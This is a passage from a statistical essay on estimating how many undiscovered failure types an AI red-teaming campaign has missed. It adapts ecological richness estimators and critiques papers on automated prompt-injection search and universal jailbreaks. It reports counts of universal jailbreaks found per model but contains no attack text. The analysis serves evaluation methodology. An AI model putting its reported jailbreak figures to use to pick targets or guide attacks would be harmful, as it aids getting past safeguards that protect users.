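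Orlitsky and colleagues also showed that, for a given level of worst-case error, the largest usable t grows in proportion to the logarithm of n, and that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. To double t, a team with 200 failures would need 200², or 40,000. The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because the error is a fraction of the number of further failures, not of the number of new types. For 400 further failures, an error of 10% is 40 types, twice the forecast.

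The horizon shrinks further if a new type must appear several times to be useful, for instance because developers need three examples to test a fix. Hao and Li (2020) showed in *Optimal Prediction of the Number of Unseen Species with Multiplicity* that the horizon is about (log n)/μ for types that must appear at least μ times.

All of this assumes that the second campaign resembles the first. Eriksson tried several forecasting methods on messages from a social network. Eriksson's own methods did very well when the messages were shuffled, but not when they were in the order people had sent them. A red team can run the same test by forecasting the second half of its campaign from the first half, without shuffling.

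### How many theorems a language model knows

*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* applies the smoothed forecast to language models, using a procedure called KnowSum. KnowSum repeats the same query to a model many times, discards invalid answers, groups equivalent ones, counts how often each group occurs, and extrapolates. The researchers asked each of nine models 30,000 times for 20 mathematical theorems, and checked the answers against Wikipedia and two mathematical databases. For human diseases, they asked 3,000 times for 50 names. They then forecast what 100 times as many queries would add, and treated the result as the model's total knowledge.

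| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total | Share seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-V3-70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 84% |
| ChatGPT-3.5-turbo | 868 | 1,064 | 82% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 444 | 1,162 | 38% |
| Gemini-1.5-flash | 100 | 515 | 19% |

ChatGPT-4o named fewer theorems than the older ChatGPT-3.5, but its estimated total is higher. Similarly, when a red team compares two systems, the one with fewer observed failure types may have more left to find. According to the paper's summary, models typically reveal 20% to 50% of their knowledge, though in the theorem task seven of the nine revealed more than half.

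To check the method, the researchers used a half, a third and a quarter of the data to predict the hidden remainder, which corresponds to t = 1, 2 and 3. Averaged over 100 random shuffles, the forecasts closely matched the hidden answers. This is good evidence for forecasts at those values of t, but the published totals use t = 100.

At that distance the theory offers nothing. For the version of the smoothed forecast that KnowSum uses, with 600,000 requested theorems, the guaranteed error at t = 100 is about 0.8 on a scale where always guessing half the maximum scores at worst 0.25. The researchers observed that their estimates level off at around t = 80, and chose t = 100 partly for that reason. But the formula levels off whatever the data. With k fixed, its weights approach constants as t grows, and the forecast approaches

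k·f1 − [k(k − 1)/2]·f2 + [k(k − 1)(k − 2)/6]·f3 − ...

For k = 1 and k = 2, the forecast levels off at the number of types that the first- and second-order jackknives add. It would show the same plateau for a model that could produce new theorems forever. KnowSum chooses k from 6, 8 and 10, and for the invented red team these settings would level off at 43, −10 and −211 unseen types. The problem is milder in KnowSum, which uses far larger samples and reports that its totals were not very sensitive to k. However, those totals are still untested at the extrapolation distances where they matter.

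The answers aren't fully independent either, because a model that lists 20 theorems in one reply will avoid repeating itself. The estimated totals also rose when the researchers wrote clearer prompts or raised the temperature, a setting that makes the output more varied. The total depends on both the model and how it is queried, as richness does for a red team.

### Why the record sets no upper limit

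Suppose the invented team's system has another 1,000 failure types that together make up 0.5% of all failures. The chance that none of them appears among 200 failures is 0.995²⁰⁰, or 37%. If none appears, the team's record is the same as if those types did not exist, so no calculation on the record can detect them. The same is true if a million extra types make up that 0.5%.

This rules out an upper confidence limit on the total. A rule that computes a 95% limit from the record must be correct in at least 95% of campaigns on every possible system. If the original system has R types, the system with 1,000 extra types has R + 1,000, and the rule may give a limit below R + 1,000 in at most 5% of campaigns on that system. But in 37% of campaigns on that system, the extra types stay hidden, and the records follow the same probabilities as for the original system. The rule can therefore give a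 limit below R + 1,000 in at most 0.05/0.37, or 14%, of campaigns on the original system.

As the extra types' combined share of the failures shrinks toward zero, the chance that they all stay hidden approaches 100%, and the 14% falls toward 5%. This holds for any number of extra types, so the rule must give an infinite upper limit in at least 95% of campaigns.

Mao and Lindsay (2007), in *Estimating the number of classes*, used a general Poisson model to study the odds that a sample misses a species, which determine how many species to add to the observed count. They proved that any 95% upper limit on these odds that is valid for every population must be infinite at least 95% of the time. If a confidence interval always has a finite upper end, its 
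chance of containing the true value is arbitrarily close to zero for some populations. They also showed that an estimator's variability grows without bound as its bias shrinks to zero, which is a problem for attempts to correct Chao's estimate completely. They quote Good's view that, for the number of species, one can usually estimate "only an appropriate lower bound to that number".

The data can still set a lower limit on the total, because removing the types that account for the singletons and doubletons would change the record, while adding types too rare to notice would not. Mao and Lindsay give an example from genetics, in which 2,586 sequenced fragments came from 1,825 different genes. Chao's estimate of the total number of genes is about 5,900, and a less conservative lower bound is about 7,400. A lower confidence limit that holds for any pattern of abundances is about 4,400.

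The 1,000 extra types also show why forecasts avoid this problem. They raise the total by 1,000, but they raise the expected number of new types in the next 200 failures by only one.

Ecologists who catch, mark and release animals have a harder version of this problem. They record the number of occasions on which they caught each animal, much as a red team might record how many testers found each failure type. Link (2003), in *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, argued that reasonable models can fit such data equally well but imply very different totals, even with very large samples. Link (2004), in *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models*, gives worked examples. In one, with six occasions, the chance of catching an animal either varies evenly between 0.9% and 76% or takes one of three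 values, 16%, 45% and 69%. Both patterns predict exactly the same record for the animals caught, but for every 100 caught, the first implies 22 uncaught animals and the second 15. In another example, with five occasions, two standard curves give almost identical records but imply 83 and 156 uncaught animals for every 100 caught.

Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini (*On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models*, 2006) replied with conditions under which the data do determine the total within one family of curves. Link answered that the ambiguity arises between families, as Mao recounts in *On the Nonidentifiability of Population Sizes* (2008). Link's answer seems right in practice, since a team rarely has grounds for choosing the family. Farcomeni and Tardella (*Identifiability of Population Size from Capture-Recapture Data with Heterogeneous Detection Probabilities*, 2009) argue that a fuller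 likelihood, with the total as one of its parameters, overcomes the difficulty. Mao and Lindsay had found in their related model that the number of species seen does carry information of this sort about the total, but only a little.

Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2024) argue in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* that every estimate of a total depends on an assumption about how the unobserved cases relate to the observed ones, and that a good fit to the data is no evidence for that assumption. They conclude that analysts who can't find a suitable assumption should not produce an estimate from that data set.

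### Assumptions that would give an upper limit

Assuming a minimum probability for every failure type puts a limit on the total. If each type makes up at least 0.1% of failures, the number of unseen types is at most the missing mass divided by 0.001. Esty's interval for the missing mass ends at about 15%, so there would be at most about 150 unseen types and 190 in total. Lowering the minimum to 0.01% raises the limit on the total to about 1,540, so the limit depends almost entirely on the assumed minimum.

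Failure types have no natural minimum frequency, unlike species in a forest, which must each have at least one living member, or words in a dictionary, which each have at least one entry. A failure might require a rare dialect, a particular file format and a conversation of 60 turns, and each further condition makes it rarer. Orlitsky and colleagues note that theoretical work on estimating totals usually assumes a known minimum, and that estimation is impossible without one. Even a known minimum doesn't determine the total. In Link's case with six occasions, every animal had at least a 5% chance of being caught at some point, and the two answers still differed by half.

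A team can draw a safer conclusion by asking only whether it has missed any type that makes up at least a minimum share of failures. At most 31 types can each make up 3.2% or more of the failures, and a sample of 200 failures has at most a 0.15% chance of missing any given one, so the chance of missing at least one is below 5%. The invented team can therefore say with 95% confidence that its list contains every type that makes up at least 3.2% of the failures its testing produces. This requires that the failures be independent and correctly sorted into types, but it requires no assumption about rare types.

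**A curve for the abundances.** If the probabilities of the failure types follow a known curve, the team can fit it to the types it has seen and read off the rest. The choice of curve then decides the answer. The gamma distribution behind Lanumteang and Böhning's formula gave a total of 83. A power law, in which the number of types above a given probability grows steadily as that probability falls, gives no finite total. Eriksson recommends a simple forecast for it:

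new types = observed count × [(1 + t)^α − 1], where α = f1/observed count

With α = 18/40 = 0.45, this predicts 15 new types if the effort doubles, 26 if it triples and 73 if it grows tenfold, and the prediction rises without limit. The forecast for a doubling is fairly close to the others, but the tenfold forecast is more than three times Chao's figure.

Kenneth Locey and colleagues estimated the number of microbial species on Earth by extrapolating curves and scaling laws from individual communities. The statistician Amy Willis objected in 2016 that such extrapolations have no predictive power. Louca and colleagues (2019), in *A census-based estimate of Earth's bacterial and archaeal diversity*, agreed with her. They still fitted a curve, but to thousands of samples from hundreds of environments, covering the whole range they wanted to describe. Their estimate was about a million times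 lower than Locey's.

Lennon and Locey (2020), in *More support for Earth's massive microbiome*, replied that the same scaling laws hold in Louca's data, where richness grows with sample size to the power 0.51, compared with 0.47 in their own data. This agreement shows that the laws describe samples well, but it doesn't test the extrapolation beyond them. Over 20 orders of magnitude, even the difference between 0.47 and 0.51 changes the estimate sixfold. A red team has less reason than a microbiologist to trust a fitted curve, because its abundances depend on which attacks its testers like to try and how its judge divides failures into types, and no theory predicts the shape of the resulting distribution.

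A Bayesian team would assign a prior probability to each possible total before testing, then update those probabilities with the record. If the prior gives a finite upper limit, so does the updated estimate, but the data barely affect the upper end. In the example of extra types that share 0.5% of the failures, the record lowers the probabilities of 1,000 extra types and of a million by the same factor, because both had a 37% chance of staying hidden. A team that thought a million ten times less likely than 1,000 before testing should still think so afterwards. A prior based on much larger campaigns against similar systems might be useful, as long as the systems really are similar. Otherwise, the team should label the upper limit as an opinion.

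Another option is to replace the total with a measure that gives less weight to rare types. *Robust estimation of microbial diversity in theory and in practice* recommends Shannon or Simpson diversity over the number of species for this reason. Simpson diversity is the number of equally common types for which two randomly chosen failures would be of the same type as often as they are in the record. For the invented team it is about 10, and adding a thousand very rare types would hardly change it. This insensitivity is a weakness in red teaming, where a rare failure may be the one that matters.

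### Whether a finite total exists

The argument so far assumes that there is a total to estimate. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos (2026), in *Vulnerability Abundance*, prove that the number of vulnerabilities in software is infinite. Their proof is a 622-line C program called the Vulnerability Factory. It contains 11 classic flaws, and every time it runs, it writes and compiles a new module with five more. In module n, one buffer has size 16 + n, another has size 8 + n, and so on, so an exploit for one module has to be adapted for the next. After k runs there are 11 + 5k vulnerabilities, and k has no limit.

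The mathematics is simple, but the result depends on what counts as a distinct vulnerability. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos expect the objection that a different buffer size doesn't make a different flaw. They answer that the CVE rules count by component, that each module is a separate library, and that a developer can patch one without touching the others. They add that the result holds even if a critic rejects four of the five templates. However, all five are open to the objection that every module comes from the same generator, so a developer who corrects the generator's templates prevents all future copies. Someone who sorts flaws by cause could reasonably count 16, the original 11 plus the five templates.

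The proof also doesn't apply to ordinary programs, and the paper says it may well be possible to find and fix every vulnerability in a well-engineered piece of software. For a chat assistant, the number of failure types is trivially finite, because the model reads a limited number of tokens from a fixed vocabulary and so can have only finitely many conversations, though far more than anyone could test. If the list of failure types is open and the rule for sorting failures into types is fine enough, the total may be effectively infinite even though it is technically finite.

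Security researchers have long debated whether the number of undiscovered vulnerabilities matters. In Dan Geer's version of the question, cited by Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos, each repair makes a system noticeably safer if undiscovered vulnerabilities are sparse, but makes almost no difference if they are dense. An infinite number of failure types doesn't by itself make repairs pointless, because some types can cause far more failures than others. The 40 types on the invented team's list account for about 91% of the failures in its testing. Repairs that worked would remove those failures whether the other 9% came from 20 types or from infinitely many.

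## Comparing campaigns of different sizes

A longer campaign finds more failure types, so a difference in type counts may not reflect a difference between models. Suppose that model A, the chat assistant from the invented campaign, has 40 types among 200 failures, and that another team found 28 types in model B but stopped testing after 100 failures. The gap may exist only because B's team had fewer failures to sort.

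Automated red teaming has the same problem. *SIRAJ* (2025) describes a system for testing AI agents in which the number of unique risk outcomes keeps rising as the generator produces more outcomes. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) postulates that the number of named failure modes grows logarithmically with the number of failures observed, so each doubling of the failures would add about the same number of modes.

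Dividing the number of types by the number of failures doesn't solve this, because later failures are more often repeats, so the ratio tends to fall as testing continues. Model A has 0.20 types per failure and model B has 0.28, which makes B's failures look more varied. Wei and colleagues' discovery rate, the number of unique vulnerabilities per unit of time, has the same weakness.

### Cutting the larger campaign to size

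Ecologists compare samples of different sizes by calculating how many species the larger sample would have contained if it had been as small as the other. This is called rarefaction. Howard Sanders introduced it in 1968 for seabed animals, and Stuart Hurlbert corrected the formula in 1971.

The invented team could draw 100 of its 200 failures at random, count the types, repeat this thousands of times and take the average. The formula gives that average directly. A type seen Xᵢ times is missing from a draw of m failures only if all m come from the other n − Xᵢ failures, so

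expected types in m failures = observed count − Σ C(n − Xᵢ, m)/C(n, m)

where C(n, m) is again the number of ways to choose m failures out of n. With n = 200 and m = 100, the draw misses a singleton half the time, a doubleton 24.9% of the time, a type seen three times 12.3% of the time and a type seen four times 6.1% of the time. It almost never misses the six common types. The expected number of missing types is

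18 × 0.5 + 8 × 0.249 + 5 × 0.123 + 3 × 0.061 = 11.8

which leaves 28.2. Model A would have shown about 28 types in 100 failures, the same as model B, so the difference in effort accounts for the whole gap.

The estimate of 28.2 types has a standard error of about 2.9, and B's count would vary by about as much if its team repeated the campaign. A sample of 100 failures would therefore show a clear difference between the models only if B's count were below about 20 or above about 36.

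A team can also extrapolate from the smaller campaign instead of cutting down the larger one. Chao and colleagues consider this reliable up to about double the sample size. If B's record had 16 singletons and 5 doubletons, about as many as half of A's record would contain, their formula would predict 40 types after 200 failures.

The comparison changes if both teams made 5,000 attempts and B failed half as often as A. A then shows more types for the same effort, but its failures are no more varied than B's. Comparing at equal numbers of attempts is fairer for estimating what an attacker with a given budget could find, while comparing at equal numbers of failures is better for deciding whether A fails in more ways or just more often. A report that compares two models should state whether it held attempts or failures equal.

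Rarefaction corrects only for sample size. If the teams used different attacks, judges or definitions of a failure type, rarefying to the same number of failures doesn't make their counts of failure types comparable. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) summarizes Chouldechova and colleagues as concluding that red-teaming results, mainly attack success rates, rarely meet the conditions for valid comparison between systems. Comparing counts of failure types requires at least as much care.

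### Comparing at equal sample coverage

A sample of 100 failures may reveal nearly every type in a simple system and only a fraction of the types in a more complicated one. Chao and Jost therefore proposed cutting samples to the same sample coverage instead of the same size. The coverage that a smaller sample of m failures would have had is approximately

1 − Σ (Xᵢ/n) · C(n − Xᵢ, m)/C(n − 1, m)

For model A, this gives a coverage of 84% after 100 failures and 91% after all 200. If model B's coverage is also 84%, both methods cut A's record to 100 failures and 28 types.

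The main argument for comparing campaigns at equal coverage is that it preserves the ratio between their numbers of failure types. Suppose one system has 10 equally common failure types and another has 20. After 20 failures from each, the expected numbers of types found are 8.8 and 12.8, a ratio of less than 1.5. Coverage of the second system is then 64%. At the same coverage, the expected number for the first system is 6.4, and the ratio is exactly two.

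Comparing at equal sample size and at equal coverage gave very different results for the Costa Rican beetles. The raw counts were 140 species at the second-growth site and 112 at the old-growth site, where the catch was much smaller. The second-growth count drops to 70 species when each site is represented by 237 beetles, and to 31 when both are compared at 65% coverage. Both methods reverse the raw ranking, but the old-growth site is 1.6 times as rich at equal sample size and 3.6 times as rich at equal coverage.

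The two methods can also disagree about which system has more types. This is most likely when one type dominates the failures of one system. Suppose that an "even" model has 40 equally common types, while a "lopsided" model has one type that makes up 60% of its failures and 80 others that make up 0.5% each:

| | Even model | Lopsided model |
|---|---|---|
| Types in total | 40 | 81 |
| Expected types after 100 failures | 37 | 33 |
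| Sample coverage after 100 failures | 92% | 76% |
| Expected types at 76% coverage | 30 | 33 |

About 60 of the lopsided model's 100 failures are repeats of one type, so only about 40 can reveal other types. Comparing the models at equal sample size therefore ranks them wrongly, while comparing them at equal coverage ranks them correctly. With only 50 failures from the lopsided model, however, equal coverage wouldn't help, because both methods would put the even model first.

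Comparing campaigns at equal coverage also has a practical weakness when they are small, because the team has to estimate the coverage. With 100 failures, 16 singletons and 5 doubletons, Esty's formula gives model B's coverage a standard error of about five percentage points. Model A would have shown 21 types at about 80% coverage and 35 types at about 89%. If the estimate of B's coverage is off by one standard error, the comparison shifts by about seven types, which is more than twice the standard error of the equal-size figure.

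*On species richness and rarefaction* treats equal-size and equal-coverage comparisons as measuring different characteristics of richness, so neither can replace the other. Equal coverage is the better choice for claims about which model has more kinds of failure if both campaigns are large enough to estimate coverage to within a percentage point or two. With only one or two hundred failures, a team should use the equal-size comparison as its main result and equal coverage as a check. The team shouldn't rank the models if the two comparisons disagree.

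Comparing two Chao1 estimates is riskier than either, because the lower bound may fall much further short for one model than for the other.

### Diversity indices and their corrections

Many papers report a diversity index instead of a count. The common indices belong to one family, the Hill numbers, which depend on a parameter q called the order:

Hill number of order q = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

The Hill number of order 0 counts every type equally, so it equals the richness. The formula is undefined at order 1, but its limit as q approaches 1 is e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ is the Shannon entropy. The Hill number of order 2 is the Simpson diversity, 1/Σ pᵢ². All three are effective numbers of types, so a value of 10 means that the system is as diverse, by that measure, as one with 10 equally common types. Chao and colleagues recommend reporting at least these three, which they describe as the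 diversity of all species, typical species and dominant species.

Each index is too low on average when a team computes it directly from a small sample, and each has its own correction. The usual correction for order 0 is Chao1, which raises the hypothetical team's count from 40 types to about 60.

The entropy of the invented record is 2.820, so its effective number of types of order 1 is e^2.820 = 16.8. The main part of the bias in the entropy is −(number of types − 1)/(2n). The Miller-Madow correction adds this amount back, using the observed number of types in place of the true number. For this record the correction is 39/400 = 0.0975, which raises the effective number to 18.5. When many types are unseen, the observed number is too low, so the correction is too small.

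The Chao-Shen estimator instead multiplies each observed share by the sample coverage, to leave room for the unseen types. It then divides each type's contribution to the entropy by the estimated chance of having seen that type at all. A singleton's share falls from 0.50% to 0.455%, which gives it a 60% chance of appearing in 200 failures, so its contribution is divided by 0.6. The result for the invented team is 20.9. A later estimator used by Chao and colleagues gives 19.8.

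**Order 2.** The sum of squared shares is the chance that two failures drawn from the record share a type, if the same failure can be drawn twice. A failure always matches itself, which makes the sum too large and the diversity too low. The remedy is to count only pairs of different failures:

Σ Xᵢ(Xᵢ − 1)/[n(n − 1)] = 3,852/39,800 = 0.0968

This is an unbiased estimate of Σ pᵢ² for any sample of two or more independent failures. Its reciprocal, 10.3, is a nearly unbiased estimate of Simpson diversity. The uncorrected estimate is 9.9.

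It helps to compare these results with the two hypothetical systems that produce almost the same record, one with 60 failure types and one with 100. The true values below assume that the six common types keep the proportions they have in the invented record:

| Order | Uncorrected | Corrected | True value, 60 types | True value, 100 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (richness) | 40 | 60 | 60 | 100 |
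| 1 (Shannon) | 16.8 | 18.5 to 20.9 | 19.6 | 20.3 |
| 2 (Simpson) | 9.9 | 10.3 | 10.2 | 10.1 |

Simpson diversity is insensitive to rare types, which makes it easy to estimate but unable to distinguish the two systems. It is even slightly lower for the system with 100 types. Shannon diversity differs between the two by less than one effective type. If a red team picks an index for its stability in small samples, that index will give little weight to rare failures, however harmful they are.

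Spider data that Chao and colleagues analyse show the same pattern. The researchers who collected the spiders found 252, of 37 species, in forest plots where they had felled the hemlocks, and 168 in plots where they had killed the trees but left them standing. Cutting the larger sample to 168 spiders lowers its richness by 14%, its Shannon diversity by 4% and its Simpson diversity by 1%.

Which plots were more diverse also depends on the index. At 168 spiders, the felled plots have higher richness (31.7 species against 26) and higher Shannon diversity. The plots with standing trees have higher Simpson diversity (7.8 against 6.7), because a single species made up 88 of the 252 spiders in the felled plots. The confidence intervals overlap, so none of these differences is reliable at that sample size. Similarly, a red-teaming report that gave only one index could make either of two models appear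 to have more diverse failures, depending on the index it used.

### Evenness scores in ASPIRE

*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that searches for prompt-injection vulnerabilities in AI agents. The paper counts each distinct combination of consequence, injection method and environment as one vulnerability if at least one test confirmed it. It also measures how evenly the vulnerabilities are spread across types of consequence and across injection methods.

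One of their scores is the unbiased form of the Gini-Simpson index, which estimates the chance that two vulnerabilities drawn at random belong to different categories. For consequences, the score is 0.736 with Gemini 3.7 Flash as the attacker and 0.475 with the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The reciprocal of one minus the index is a Hill number of order 2, which is easier to interpret. The two scores correspond to about 3.8 and 1.9 equally common consequences.

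Each combination counts once, so one that worked twenty times has the same weight as one that worked once. The scores therefore describe how varied the list of vulnerabilities is rather than how varied the failures are, and a reader can't recover the numbers of singletons and doubletons from them.

The other score is normalised Shannon entropy, H/ln K, where K is the number of categories. He et al. write that it heavily penalizes the omission of rare categories, which is true if K is the length of a fixed list. If K counts only the categories found, missing the rare ones can raise the score. For example, the invented record scores 0.76 over its 40 types, but if the team had missed the 18 singletons, it would score 0.80 over the other 22.

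He and colleagues don't correct the entropy for sample size, but this matters little with so few categories. With eight categories and 50 vulnerabilities, for example, the Miller-Madow correction would add only about 0.03, while their entropy scores for consequences range from 0.593 to 0.903.

Sample size matters more for the vulnerability counts. The system has one component that looks for new vulnerabilities and another that follows up on promising ones. Together they found 96 vulnerabilities, and 52.4% of tests succeeded. The exploring component alone found 81, with a 40.0% success rate, and the follow-up component alone found 24, with a 45.5% success rate.

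Rarefaction can be approximated without frequency counts. The curve of types against failures gets flatter as it rises, so a random three quarters of the failures will show, on average, at least three quarters of the types. If each version ran the same number of tests, cutting the full system's successes to the exploring component's number would leave between 73 and 96 vulnerabilities. The component found 81, which is within that range, so its shorter list may reflect only its lower success rate. Cutting to the follow-up component's number would leave at least 83, far more than the 24 that component found, so its lower success rate does not explain that difference.

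### Discounting near-duplicates in the AI Security Leaderboard

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested the same 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks on several models. They call a jailbreak universal if it works on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five domains, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. They found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model was tested with equal effort, but many of the 63 could be variants of one idea.

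To allow for this, they calculate an effective number of successful jailbreaks:

effective number = (Σ wᵥ)² / Σᵤ Σᵥ wᵤ·ρᵤᵥ·wᵥ

The weight wᵥ is the estimated chance that jailbreak v passes both a quick screening and a longer test of whether it is universal. The similarity ρᵤᵥ is the number of building blocks that jailbreaks u and v share, divided by the number that at least one of them uses. Both counts exclude any block that every candidate contains. Each jailbreak has a similarity of one with itself.

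If no two jailbreaks share a block, the formula reduces to (Σ wᵥ)²/Σ wᵥ², which is the Hill number of order 2 with the weights as abundances. Overlap makes the denominator larger and the effective number smaller. For ten jailbreaks with equal weights, the results are:

| Similarity of every pair | Effective number |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1 |

Similarity between jailbreaks lowers the effective number steeply. If every pair has a similarity of 0.5, the effective number stays below two however many jailbreaks the testers find. Like any count of failure types, it also depends on the definition of similarity. Two jailbreaks that share no blocks may still exploit the same weakness in the model, and the formula would count them as fully distinct.

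Timm and colleagues use the result in estimating what it costs an attacker to find one universal jailbreak. They multiply the cost by the ratio of the effective number without the similarity discount to the effective number with it. In the example with a similarity of 0.5, the cost would be 5.5 times as high.

The discount for similarity is hard to justify for the attacker they describe, who tries candidates in random order and stops at the first success. The average wait for that success depends on how many candidates work, not on whether they resemble each other. The discount makes more sense for a developer, who may be able to block ten similar jailbreaks with one repair.

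The effective number corrects for counting one idea several times, but it does not estimate what the 1,000 candidates missed out of more than 100 million possible combinations. The search was random, though, so it comes closer than most red teaming to the sampling that rarefaction assumes. To compare the variety of the two models' weaknesses, one could repeatedly draw 18 of Grok's 63 jailbreaks and compare the average effective number of those draws with Gemini's.

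A larger count may also come from better-targeted attacks. When experts assembled 500 jailbreaks from the same building blocks, 385 were universal for Grok 4.5. Timm and colleagues conclude that the experts had improved attacks on the same weaknesses instead of finding new ones. Their evidence is that random and expert-made jailbreaks succeeded in much the same models and domains, which suggests but doesn't show that the underlying weaknesses were the same.

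### Error rates and failure clusters in ProbeLLM

Huang and colleagues used ProbeLLM to test 12 language models and grouped each model's wrong answers into clusters. Models with higher error rates had more clusters (correlation 0.864). They infer that such models tend to have more diverse failures, and that the number of clusters reflects that diversity and is not "an artifact of the discovery process".

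The experiment can't support that inference, because the models had the same number of tests but different numbers of failures. Each model had 100 tests on each of five benchmarks, so its number of failures was about 500 times its average error rate. The correlation between clusters and error rate is therefore also a correlation between clusters and sample size, which here is the number of failures. Even if all 12 models had the same mix of failures, the ones that failed more often would tend to produce more clusters.

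For four of the models, the published figures are enough to compare the two numbers:

| Model | Failures in 500 tests | Clusters | Clusters per 100 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 400 | 19 | 4.8 |
| Ministral 14B | 325 | 18 | 5.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 293 | 11 | 3.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 209 | 10 | 4.8 |

Llama had nearly twice as many clusters as DeepSeek, but also nearly twice as many failures. The last column has no clear relation to the error rate, though it is only a rough guide because clusters don't increase in proportion to failures.

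A second experiment compared older and newer models on four benchmarks. From GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.2, the number of clusters fell from 16 to 5, and Huang and colleagues suggest that newer models are eliminating whole categories of error. At 100 tests per benchmark, the number of failures also fell, from about 301 to 114. The Mistral models fit the explanation less well, because the oldest and newest both had 16 clusters even though failures fell from about 322 to 228. The newest model's failures may therefore have been more varied.

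Sample size doesn't explain all of the paper's results. ProbeLLM's failures formed more clusters than failures from existing benchmarks did, although for three of the four models compared, ProbeLLM's clusters contained no more failures in total. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 149 ProbeLLM failures formed 11 clusters, while 228 benchmark failures formed two. Huang and colleagues used equal numbers of failures from each source when they tested how much the two sets of clusters overlap.

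Huang and colleagues could test their claim about diversity with the same precaution. GPT-OSS-20B had the fewest failures in the main experiment, about 185, so they could draw 185 failures at random from each of the 12 models, cluster them again and average the number of clusters over many draws. If models with higher error rates still had more clusters, their failures really would be more diverse.

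## When attackers search instead of sampling at random

The estimates of the missing mass, the total and future finds all treat failures as independent draws from fixed probabilities. A program that sends randomly chosen prompts and ignores the responses comes close to this. In most red teams, however, testers follow up attacks that work, look for attacks nobody has tried, tell each other what they have found, and stop when new finds become rare. These habits change the number of singletons even when the number of unseen types stays the same.

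### How four habits distort the record

Suppose that the invented team's 200 failures really were independent, so that its estimates of 9% for the missing mass and 60 for the total are sound. The table compares that record with what the team would have written down if it had found the same 40 types in other ways:

| What the team does | Failures recorded | f1 | f2 | Estimated missing mass | Chao's total |
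|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes independent attempts only | 200 | 18 | 8 | 9% | 60 |
| Also follows up 12 singletons, each with one variation that works | 212 | 6 | 20 | 3% | 41 |
| Also shares six singletons with colleagues, who reproduce each one once | 206 | 12 | 14 | 6% | 45 |
| Records only the first failure of each type | 40 | 40 | 0 | 100% | 800 |

The team has missed the same types in every row, so the true chance that another independent failure would be of a new type is also the same.

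When attackers try variations of attacks that already worked, the search looks complete. Twelve extra failures turn 12 singletons into doubletons, and Chao's estimate of the number of unseen types falls from 20 to about one. The variations show that 12 known types are easy to trigger again, but give no information about other types. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) report in *AUTOPI* that automated red-teamers similarly often settle on a few attack styles.

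Avoiding known types has the opposite effect. Suppose a system has only 12 failure types, and testers avoid those they have already found until they have found each type once. All 12 are then singletons, so the estimated missing mass is 100%, and the bias-corrected form of Chao's estimate adds about 60 unseen types, even though none are left.

Sharing finds can raise or lower the estimates. Colleagues who reproduce a shared attack reduce the number of singletons, as in the third row of the table. If they instead treat the attack as covered and stop looking for it, the share of singletons rises, because a type that several people would have found independently appears only once.

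A team that stops when it no longer finds new failure types will, on average, underestimate the missing mass, because some runs without a new type are only bad luck. In the small system with types A, B and C, which have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a team that stops as soon as two failures in a row show nothing new will end 24% of its campaigns after three failures of a single type. The estimated missing mass is then 0%, although the true figure is at least 40%. Across all campaigns that use this stopping rule, the estimate averages 12% and the true missing mass 18%. With a fixed limit of five failures, by contrast, the estimate was too high on average. The underestimation is smaller in a long campaign, where one run without a new type changes f1/n less.

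### The STADS framework

Software testers have studied these problems most closely, because a fuzzer can generate millions of inputs in an hour and researchers can check an estimate by running the fuzzer longer. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats each generated input as a caught animal and each kind of program behaviour as a species. In its main example, a behaviour is the path an input takes through the program's code, together with whether the program crashed.

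An input that causes a new kind of crash therefore also shows a new behaviour. This gives a bound:

chance that the next input reveals a new bug ≤ chance that it reveals a new behaviour ≈ f1/n

Böhme ran a popular fuzzer called AFL on libjpeg-turbo, a library that many browsers use to read images:

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
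| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Share of all paths found, by Chao1 | 78% | 98% |

After a week, AFL had found 5,392 paths and Chao1 put the total at 5,408. The program never crashed.

If the inputs had been independent, the rule of three would have put an upper limit of 0.024 in a million (3 divided by 124.8 million) on the chance of a crash, about a thirtieth of the figure from new paths. But AFL adapts as it runs, so the chance of a crash can rise when it reaches a new part of the program. A crash count of zero doesn't reflect this risk, while a steady supply of new paths shows that the program still has unexplored behaviour.

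A red team could use the same bound if it sorted all responses, not just failures, into types of behaviour. It would then have an estimate before it found its first failure. The bound would be loose, though, because most new behaviour is harmless.

The framework allows a strong preference for certain inputs, provided the preference doesn't change. Böhme gives the example of a compiler fuzzer that writes more programs with loops because loops have exposed more bugs in the past, and the estimates remain valid for it. Similarly, a red team can use role-play prompts for 80% of its attempts and still apply the formulas, as long as it keeps to that share from the first day to the last.

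Tools at the other extreme analyse a program's code and construct each input to take a path that no earlier input took. Böhme writes that the framework "explicitly does not apply" to them, because the probability of a path drops to zero once the tool has found it. Testers who never return to a known failure type create the same problem.

### When one input shows many new behaviours

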